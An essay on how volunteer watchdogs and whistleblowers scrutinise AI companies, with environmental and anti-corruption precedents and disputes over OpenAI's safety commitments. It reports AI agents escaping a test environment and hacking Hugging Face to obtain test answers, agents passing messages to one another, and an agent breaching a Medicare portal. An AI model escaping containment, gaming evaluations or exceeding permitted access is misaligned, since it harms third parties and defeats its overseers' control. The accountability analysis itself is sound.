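# Citizen Watchdogs and Whistleblowers at AI Companies: Precedents, Legal Limits and Reporting Channels

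## Who watches AI companies, and what they can see

Citizen watchdogs and whistleblowers hold companies to account without the powers of a regulator. Watchdogs are volunteers, researchers and small nonprofits who compare what an AI company publishes with what it promised or how its products behave, and tell the public about discrepancies. Whistleblowers are people who work or used to work inside the company and report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Both kinds of scrutiny are older than AI, but in AI both are limited because the company that builds a model holds most of the evidence about its risks.

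Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names eight of them as makers of noteworthy models: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Lawmakers set a more precise threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives this threshold as 10^26 arithmetic operations in California and 10^25 in the European Union.

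AI companies tell the public about risk mainly through two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to each risk level. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one, and they can be fined for not following it. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can compare the two to check whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results as planned. However, the developer writes both documents. A reader can notice that a promised test is missing from the system card, but cannot tell from the card whether the company ran a test badly or left out an unfavorable result.

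Closing that gap takes access that outsiders rarely have. The EU's Code of Practice is a rulebook that developers can sign to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Kodama and Chen list what it expects an evaluation team to receive where the risk calls for it. The list includes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out), a version with few of the usual refusals, details of the training data, and at least twenty business days before release. The public gets only the finished product. The Code makes the deepest access conditional on the security of the model. This is reasonable, since giving a dangerous model's internals to every volunteer who asked would create its own hazard.

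The volume of records is a further obstacle. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision using tools such as a browser or a command line, and the record of what they did sits in the developer's logs. When OpenAI searched its logs in 2026 for agents that had misbehaved, the search covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. No volunteer could repeat that search, even with the data. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" across the industry, with gaps in information about safety practices and testing before release. They recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators as ways to learn more than companies choose to publish.

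### Two breaches in 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, gave the first public account of the July 2026 intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company said that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. Its staff had detected the intrusion themselves, reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. They did not yet know whether the agents used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without such safeguards.

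On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals turned down, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. System cards accompany releases, so the public ordinarily has no document to read about a model like that prototype.

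According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and linked it to the breach on 20 July. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs in June, when only people at the company were in a position to raise the alarm. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were leaving one another messages on a shared software server, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the messages at the time or understand what they meant. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

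Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not know that someone had broken in. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got past the blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what followed through emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon during a daily check, and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September and the public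 on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the breach's impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI told the same outlet that its agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained instead about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected, and that it now thought it better to tell them early with partial information. He agreed that without OpenAI's email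 the breach might never have come to light.

For almost two weeks, OpenAI and the agency both knew about the breach and kept quiet. Before the announcement, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about it without mutual consent. Officials had some reason to wait, because their technicians were still checking logs, but the vulnerable portal had been offline since 15 September.

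Transparency laws would not necessarily have shortened these delays. When Fortune (2026) reported in September on misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told the magazine that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Officials with stronger powers have also had to ask OpenAI for the evidence. After the July intrusion, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* ordered the company to hand over records, including everything on how it discovered the intrusion and the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. OpenAI would have to list its internal critics to comply, and those employees may not want to be named.

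No watchdog or whistleblower uncovered either breach. Hugging Face had good detection, and OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching its own logs. OpenAI's first statement gave no date for when it had noticed the July intrusion. People familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The dates OpenAI later published match their account. The article doesn't give enough facts to tell whether these people were whistleblowers, leakers or something else.

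### Three questions and five roles

News reports often conflate five roles. We can usually tell them apart by how the person got the information, whom they told, and what rule, if any, they broke in the process.

| Role | How they got the information | Whom they tell | Rule they may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor | From evidence that anyone without inside access can lawfully obtain | Usually the public, sometimes a regulator or the company | None, if they keep to lawful evidence |
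| Whistleblower | Through present or past work inside the company | Someone able to act on a report of wrongdoing or danger | Sometimes a duty of confidentiality, which the law may override |
| Leaker | Usually through inside access, their own or someone else's | People not authorised to have it | A duty of confidentiality |
| Security researcher | By testing a system for flaws | Normally the system's owner first | None with the owner's permission; without it, possibly the law on computer access |
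| Protester | Often from what is already public | The public, the company, lawmakers | None at a lawful protest; trespass or obstruction at some others |

The Midas Project is an outside monitor. Staff who warned in 2026 about their own employers' work are closer to the second row, but how close depends on whom they told and what they disclosed. The unnamed people in the July story cannot be placed because it is unclear from the article whether they worked for OpenAI, Hugging Face or neither, or whether anyone had authorised them to talk.

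The hardest distinction is between whistleblowers and leakers. Leaking means passing confidential information to people not authorised to have it, whatever the motive and whether or not the information concerns wrongdoing. The three questions are not enough to separate the two, because the subject of the information also matters. An insider who reveals a hidden safety failure may be both a whistleblower and a leaker, while one who reveals a launch date is only a leaker.

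In a hypothetical case, Ruth Tierney, a retired hospital statistician, compares a new model's system card with the company's safety framework and finds that a promised test, on help with biological weapons, is missing. She reports this on her blog. She is an outside monitor who uses public documents and writes for the public, and she has broken no rule. If she had misread the card, she would still be an outside monitor, but she would owe the company a correction.

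Suppose instead that she works for the company and sees on an internal dashboard that the test took place and the model failed it. If she tells the head of safety and, when nothing happens, a regulator, she is a whistleblower. She may have broken her contract by going to the regulator if it makes the result confidential, and whether the company can punish her depends on the law where she works. If she sends the dashboard page to a newspaper, she has leaked it. She may also be a whistleblower, on the argument that publicity is sometimes the only way to reach people who can act, though reasonable people disagree about when that argument holds.

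She may instead be someone who has never worked at the company, who tries different phrasings on its public chatbot until it gives her the dangerous instructions that the missing test should have caught, then reports the flaw privately to the company. That makes her a security researcher, and the main question is whether she had permission. If the company invites such testing and she kept to its terms, her legal position is strong. If she found a stray password online and used it to open the company's test records, she did by hand much of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and reporting it promptly and honestly to the owner would not undo the entry. OpenAI reported the Medicare access through an inbox for members of the public who find security flaws, but the access was still an intrusion because nobody at Services Australia had agreed to a test.

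The case is harder if an employee Ruth has never met leaks the dashboard page to her by post. Ruth has no inside access and has broken into nothing, so she is still an outside monitor if she may lawfully hold the page. But the page may contain a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing the page could therefore expose her to a legal risk she did not face when reading system cards.

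Finally, she stands outside the company's office with a placard. If it repeats what was on her blog, she is protesting but disclosing nothing new. If it gives the failed score from the posted page, she is both protesting and passing on a leak. If she sits in the doorway and openly refuses to move, to press the company or the government to change its policy, she is engaged in civil disobedience, a public and deliberate breach of law.

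Her role at each point describes what she did, not whether it was right or lawful. A leak can expose a danger that every official channel had ignored, and an outside monitor who never breaks a rule can publish a careless accusation that ruins someone's reputation. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids punishment, because of who made it, what it says and who received it. The law can therefore protect Ruth when she sends the dashboard page to a regulator on Monday and leave her unprotected when she sends the same page to a reporter on Tuesday.

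## Volunteer monitoring in other fields

Citizen monitoring means that people without official powers gather evidence on whether a company or government is keeping to a rule or promise. Outside monitors like Ruth Tierney have many predecessors. Volunteers have long sampled the air near refineries, mapped radiation and inspected public works, and economists have run trials to see whether such monitoring helps. The argument for it rests on three premises: volunteers notice what officials miss, other people believe what they find, and someone with power over the offender then acts. Even accurate findings can change nothing if nobody believes them or if the only office that could act is unwilling to.

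### Air samples from the fence line

On 22 August 1994 a refinery in Rodeo, California, then owned by Unocal, began to leak Catacarb, a chemical refineries use to treat gases. The leak lasted sixteen days. According to *Citizen Engineers at the Fenceline*, in Issues in Science and Technology, workers were told to hose down the leaking unit and keep operating, while people in neighbouring Crockett, who knew nothing of the leak, developed sore throats, nausea and dizziness. O'Rourke and Macey's *Community Environmental Policing* (2003) recounts that local regulators failed to identify or control the leak, and that the residents sued. In 1995 their lawyers paid to develop a cheap air sampler that people could operate themselves, which became known as the bucket.

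*The Untapped Promise of Citizen Science for Environmental Policy* (Ottinger) describes how residents sample air with a bucket. A resident who smells something at night sets the bucket in the yard, pumps the air out of it and opens a valve, which draws the polluted air into a plastic bag inside. She mails the bag to a laboratory, which measures the chemicals in it. *Ensuring the Bucket's Continued Place in the Frontline Community Toolbox* (Ottinger and Dosemagen, 2020) reports that before the bucket, refinery neighbours had no way to find out what was in their air.

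Unocal settled the lawsuit in 1997 for $80 million, shared among more than 6,000 residents. The money compensated them for the original leak, so the settlement is poor evidence that bucket samples persuaded anyone. The leak also led to an agreement between Unocal and the community for permanent monitors along the refinery fence, including one that could measure 30 chemicals in real time. Denny Larson, an environmental organiser, simplified the bucket, wrote a manual for it and formed the first "bucket brigades" in 1996. The idea reached Louisiana's petrochemical towns two years later.

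Larson argued that agencies answering a complaint often arrived too late to take a usable sample, whereas the community was already there. That is a good argument for the premise that volunteers notice more, at least for brief releases. Getting regulators to accept the samples was harder. *Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) examines a campaign in Norco, Louisiana, where African American residents of the Diamond subdivision, some living fifty feet from the plant, wanted Shell Chemical to buy their homes so that they could move away.

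Louisiana's limits for about 100 toxic air pollutants are averages, over eight hours for some chemicals and a year for others. The state's own monitors filled steel canisters slowly, at a constant rate, to produce averages that officials could compare with the limits. Residents filled their buckets when the air seemed worst and compared the results with the same limits. If a flare sends a chemical to 100 times its annual limit for one hour, a bucket filled during that hour will show an alarming figure, but averaged over the year's 8,760 hours, the episode adds only about 1 percent of the limit. If the air is clean for the rest of the year, a regulator can truthfully say that it meets the standard.

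The residents were disputing the standard itself. They thought repeated short peaks could make people ill, a reasonable view given that North Carolina sets one-hour limits for chemicals that irritate quickly. Ottinger, who volunteered for the brigades while she studied them, concluded that standards both helped and hurt their credibility. The buckets won some credit with experts because they followed parts of accepted practice, but regulators could still dismiss the results as irrelevant to overall air quality because the sampling time did not match the standard.

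The Norco samples led to a study of the town's air that ran for several years, with industry paying and public agencies supervising. They may also have contributed to a decision to take enforcement action against Shell. In 2002 Shell agreed to buy out residents who wanted to leave. The samples were one part of a long campaign, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to these outcomes, and the state continued to judge air quality by its averages. In 2024 the state legislature passed a law setting strict standards for community air monitoring, which Science Friday reported as a legal hurdle for groups that want to use such data. Such rules can keep out bad measurements, but they can also exclude good ones if volunteers cannot afford to comply.

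### Radiation maps and exhaust pipes

Safecast, a volunteer network, began soon after the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, when official radiation readings were sparse and hard to apply to a particular street. Its volunteers built a device that combined a Geiger counter with a GPS receiver and attached it to their cars. As they drove, it recorded the radiation level and location every few seconds. Safecast put the readings on a public map and let anyone reuse them without asking permission.

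People of varying skill had assembled Safecast's devices by hand, so there was reason to doubt the data. Coletti and colleagues (2017) compared it with the US Department of Energy's aerial survey of Fukushima Prefecture in the *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity*. The two sets of readings were highly correlated, although the survey's were generally higher. That gap matters little for finding the most contaminated places, but more for determining whether a particular street is above a legal limit. Safecast gave residents local information and everyone a way to check official figures. Its effect on the Japanese government's conduct is harder to trace, because ministries were expanding their own measurements over the same period.

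The Volkswagen case started with paid engineers and no suspicion of fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars built for the stricter American limits ran clean. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 the team reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers.

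The California Air Resources Board, which regulates vehicle emissions in the state, and the US Environmental Protection Agency then ran their own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014 to update their software. When the Board found that recalled cars still polluted on the road, the regulators declined to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained why. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in the cars detected laboratory tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. It later agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, and to $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

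Without reading Volkswagen's code, the university team compared how its cars behaved in two settings and found a difference too large to explain away. Their finding would probably have ended as an awkward technical report if regulators had lacked laboratories to repeat the work or the power to keep new models off the market.

### What the field trials found

People remember cases like Volkswagen because they led to results. Field trials correct for this bias, since researchers randomly choose whom citizens monitor and count failures as well as successes.

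The largest of these trials tests on its own whether someone with power will act. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 24,620 Chinese plants that together account for more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions. Automatic equipment measures each plant's emissions, and the government publishes the figures hourly alongside the legal limits. Officials therefore already had evidence they had no reason to doubt, yet more than a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019.

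The researchers randomly assigned the plants to three groups and ran the trial from May to December 2020. They left about a seventh of the plants alone. When a plant in the second, much larger group broke a limit, a volunteer complained privately, either to the local regulator by direct message, website form or hotline, or to the firm by telephone. When a plant in the third group, also about a seventh of the total, broke a limit, a volunteer posted nearly the same complaint publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and tagged the regulator. Compared with the plants left alone, private complaints cut the daily rate of violations by about 24 percent and public complaints cut it by about 62 percent. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions by 12.2 percent. The gains came almost entirely from plants that had broken the limits in the weeks before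 the trial.

The researchers paid a promotion company to add likes and shares to half of the public posts, which brought the average to about 10 per post, compared with fewer than one for an ordinary post. Regulators were 40 percent more likely to reply to the boosted posts and nearly 65 percent more likely to carry out an on-site inspection. Local officials had told the team that preventing unrest over pollution was a main aim of their work, and that directors had lost their jobs over it. The version of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 likewise attributes the effect to regulators shifting their attention from economic growth to avoiding public anger. Officials who worry less about public anger might not respond in the same way. A real campaign that bought likes would also risk its reputation.

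Regulators in the trial did not seem to neglect other plants in order to deal with the ones that drew complaints. In cities where the researchers targeted more plants, violations among the rest stayed level or fell. The raw data contained many false alarms, because the equipment can give abnormally high readings after a plant has stopped production. Twelve graduate students spent four to five hours a day checking the data. Only 5,366 of 12,596 apparent violations were confirmed, so most complaints would have been wrong if volunteers had reported every one.

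The main evidence on the other side is a trial in Indonesia, reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007). It covered 608 villages that were each about to surface a road with a public grant, typically about $8,800. To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads, surveyed material prices, asked villagers what wages they had received, and compared the total with the village's reported spending. The average gap was about 24 percent.

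Olken told some villages in advance that government auditors would definitely come, when the usual chance of an audit was about 4 percent. Missing spending in these villages fell by about eight percentage points. The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so dishonest officials risked public shame even though prosecutions were rare. In other villages, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials account for the money, some with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40 percent and villagers wrote hundreds of comments per village, but missing spending fell only slightly on average, and the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

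The invitations reduced the money missing from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check because the wages were theirs. They had no effect on the money missing from sand, rocks and gravel, which made up about three-quarters of spending. Each villager loses a little from a thin road and can leave it to somebody else to complain, which economists call free-riding. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village leaders could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

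Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the average also hid a difference between villages. Encouraging villagers to take part greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was coming, but the effect disappeared where one was. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that people stop watching when they believe a competent official is doing it for them. If so, Olken's result understates what citizens can do on their own, and the combined effect of citizen and official monitoring may be smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

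*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) describes an experiment with 50 rural clinics in Uganda. In half of the communities, facilitators showed residents and staff how their clinic was performing and helped them agree on improvements, which residents would then monitor. A year later, more people were using those clinics, and the death rate of children under five was about a third lower than in the comparison communities.

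Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tried to copy the programme as closely as possible on a larger scale, with 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Each centre in the programme got a report card that compared it with the district average. Around 100 residents met to discuss it, staff met separately, and the two sides signed a joint agreement that organisers revisited every six months. After twenty months the programme had not increased residents' monitoring of the staff, their use of the centres or children's survival, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects on these. Quality of care improved by 0.070 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.077, both well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect.

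Raffler and colleagues think the improvement came from the staff's own reaction to seeing their results, since residents had not put more pressure on them. They attribute the gap between the two trials to timing. Health in Uganda was much worse when Björkman and Svensson ran their trial about ten years earlier, and the later programme did reduce child mortality in the poorest areas, where it had been highest at the start. That explanation is plausible, although looking for effects in subgroups after finding no overall effect can mislead researchers. Chance may also have contributed, since a trial with 50 clinics is more likely to overstate an effect than one with 187. The later trial is the better guide to what such a programme would achieve now.

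### Citizens as treaty inspectors

Societal verification is a proposal for citizen monitoring in arms control. A state that signs a disarmament treaty would also pass a law giving its citizens the right, and in some versions the duty, to report violations to an international authority. Its best-known advocate was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, but a secret weapons programme needs many workers, any of whom could reveal it.

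If each of n people who know about a violation has an independent probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.5 percent, that chance is 22 percent with 50 people and above 99 percent with 1,000. A government can lower p for everyone at once by picking loyal staff and punishing the first person to speak as a warning to others. If p falls to 0.05 percent, the chance with 1,000 people drops to about 39 percent.

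The main objection is that a state that intends to cheat will not protect the people who would expose it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, was abducted by Israeli agents and spent 18 years in prison. The scheme would also work best in open countries, where journalists and courts already make cheating hard, and worst in closed ones, so a treaty relying on it would bind the two sides unequally. False or malicious reports could start a crisis, and many citizens would regard a report to a foreign body as treason. Interest in the idea revived around 2012, when Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior arms control official at the US State Department, suggested that smartphones and social media could help ordinary people contribute to verification.

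Researchers have since brought it into proposals for AI. In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how states could check one another's compliance with rules on training and running very large models, meaning work that uses thousands of specialised chips for months. They describe six layers of verification that could each provide separate evidence. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them from outside, and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

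In this proposal the whistleblowers are staff who report on narrow subjects, out of public view. Baker and colleagues list several advantages of such programmes: they are simple, have precedents and could start soon, while most of the technical layers need years of research. They rate the programmes' effectiveness as "unclear" because it depends on how many people are in on a violation and how loyal they are, which is the same weakness as in the arithmetic above. The general public has almost no role left, and open-source information, meaning evidence that anyone can find, appears only as a supplement beside satellite images. That seems right for this purpose, since a neighbour can see that a data centre is large and hot but cannot see what its chips are computing.

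### What carries over to AI companies

None of these trials involved an AI company, so their lessons apply to AI only by analogy. Where monitoring changed conduct, the monitors could get their evidence without the offender's help. Air drifted past the fence, anyone could rent a car, and Chinese law required the plants' emissions to be posted on a public website. An AI company's published documents and public chatbot are open in much the same way. Volunteers can compare the documents with one another, as the Midas Project does, or pool what a service shows each of them, as the NYU Ad Observatory did with Facebook advertisements. Outsiders can't observe training runs, unreleased models or agents' logs in this way. Hugging Face could raise the alarm in July 2026 because the agents had left traces on its own machines.

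The Volkswagen tests are encouraging for people who worry about software they cannot read, but testing a chatbot from outside is harder. A car that fails a road test will fail if tested again, whereas a developer can change the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the same question can get a different answer each time. Good behaviour by the public product is also weak evidence that a version without safeguards, such as one a thief would want, would behave well.

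A successful complaint also needed a limit set by someone other than the offender. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, though under SB 53 a reader who spots a broken promise can at least allege a breach of law. A developer may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Officials also need a way to check an allegation. The Air Resources Board could test the same model of car itself, but a state attorney general has to ask the company, as Alabama's did after the July intrusion.

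The villagers in Olken's study checked wages because they were the ones being paid. No particular person loses money when an AI company skips a safety test, so free-riding should be at least as bad as it was with the gravel. One answer is to pay someone to do the checking, as the International Council on Clean Transportation did.

Anyone with a social media account can complain publicly, and the Chinese trial suggests that public complaints work much better than private ones. But most of the plants in that trial already owned equipment that could bring them within the limits, and had switched it off to save energy. An AI company that ran a test and left it out of the system card can fix the omission quickly. If it never ran the test, or if the model failed it, the company may have to delay a launch or withdraw a product, and none of the trials shows that citizens' complaints can make a firm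 do something that expensive.

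## Documenting an AI company from the outside

A documented finding about a company has five parts: a claim about what the company did or failed to do, the standard it should have met, preserved evidence, an inference from the evidence to the claim, and the company's reply. The volunteers in the Chinese pollution trial could skip most of this work because the government had set the limits and published the readings. People who monitor an AI company usually have to assemble all five parts themselves.

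If Ruth Tierney claims in her blog post about the missing test that the company published no result, she can hold the company to the sentence in its safety framework that promises the test. Dated copies of the framework and the system card are all the evidence she needs. Those documents cannot show that the company never ran the test, so a careful monitor asks the company whether it did.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

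On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. High is the lower of two danger levels in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and Critical is the upper one. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. But the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule it out and chose the cautious label.

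The Midas Project claimed within days that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards its framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The safeguards protect against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. They apply to large-scale use inside the company, so the claim covered OpenAI's own use of the model as well as its release to customers.

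OpenAI's Preparedness Framework named the safeguards, and SB 53, in force since January, required the company to follow the framework it had published. Until then, following it had been voluntary. According to Fortune, the law applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. It also prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance.

The Midas Project could use OpenAI's own system card as evidence. In the section on internal deployment, OpenAI wrote that it reviewed its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document its safety advisers use to judge whether protections are sufficient. It also wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work independently over long periods.

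The inference had three steps: OpenAI had classed the model as High, the framework required misalignment safeguards for that class, and the company had admitted that its monitoring fell short of them. OpenAI disputed the second step. In a note in the same section, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

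OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of a long task is less able to escape or sabotage research. The company also published its interpretation on the day of release, before anyone had accused it. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

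The evidence on autonomy was also thin. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described the model's hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that US government testers had seen it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. Because OpenAI had not set a threshold for autonomy, this evidence could not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had the degree of autonomy the company had in mind. The Midas Project did show that OpenAI had departed from its framework as several informed readers understood it. Whether that broke the law depends on who may interpret an unclear framework, and no court is known to have decided that.

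The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex has had no publicly known outcome.

The dispute over the safeguards continued with later models. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asking where the safeguards were now that a model "clearly has long-range autonomy". Different models carried out the attack, so it does not settle the February case, but OpenAI could no longer use its February defence for those models. Johnston also thought they had reached the Critical level, at which the framework called for a halt to development. He acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute.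 The definition required a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kinds.

In September, the Midas Project made a second kind of allegation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The Romanian magazine Capital lists the models concerned as a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*). According to the group, none of their system cards gave the tiers.

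OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so its results could not supply the missing tier. Anyone can check whether a tier appears in a system card, so this claim is easier to verify than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. But a missing tier, like Ruth's missing test, does not show that OpenAI skipped the assessment.

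On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI violated its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the caption does not cite SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the July incident fell outside that law's disclosure and enforcement rules. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

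### Tracking promises and policy changes

A monitor can also collect a company's promises and check each one when it falls due. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project built a website, the Seoul Tracker, to record which of them did. This method works well for promises with a deadline and a visible product, because anyone can check whether a document was online in time, but it gives little information about the document's quality.

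xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller framework in August, six months after the deadline. In the August version the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The finding is strong because the standard contains a number, so the argument is only about whether the rule covered this model.

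Other groups track promises made to governments. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) follows 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured from OpenAI when they let it restructure as a public benefit corporation. In the coalition's view, the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Outsiders can check whether the company's public conduct fits that duty, but they cannot hear what its directors discuss.

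Many company promises are too vague to track. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether they kept the commitment. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54 percent, so clearer promises are possible. The scores involve judgment, and they measure what a company wrote rather than what it does. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that readers can check them.

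Comparing successive versions of a policy shows when a company has changed its promises. The Midas Project tracks these changes on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework for legal compliance just before SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 it revised its older, more detailed policy, dropping the commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. A comparison can show that the text changed and when, but the company has to explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without logging the changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

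### Public records and incident databases

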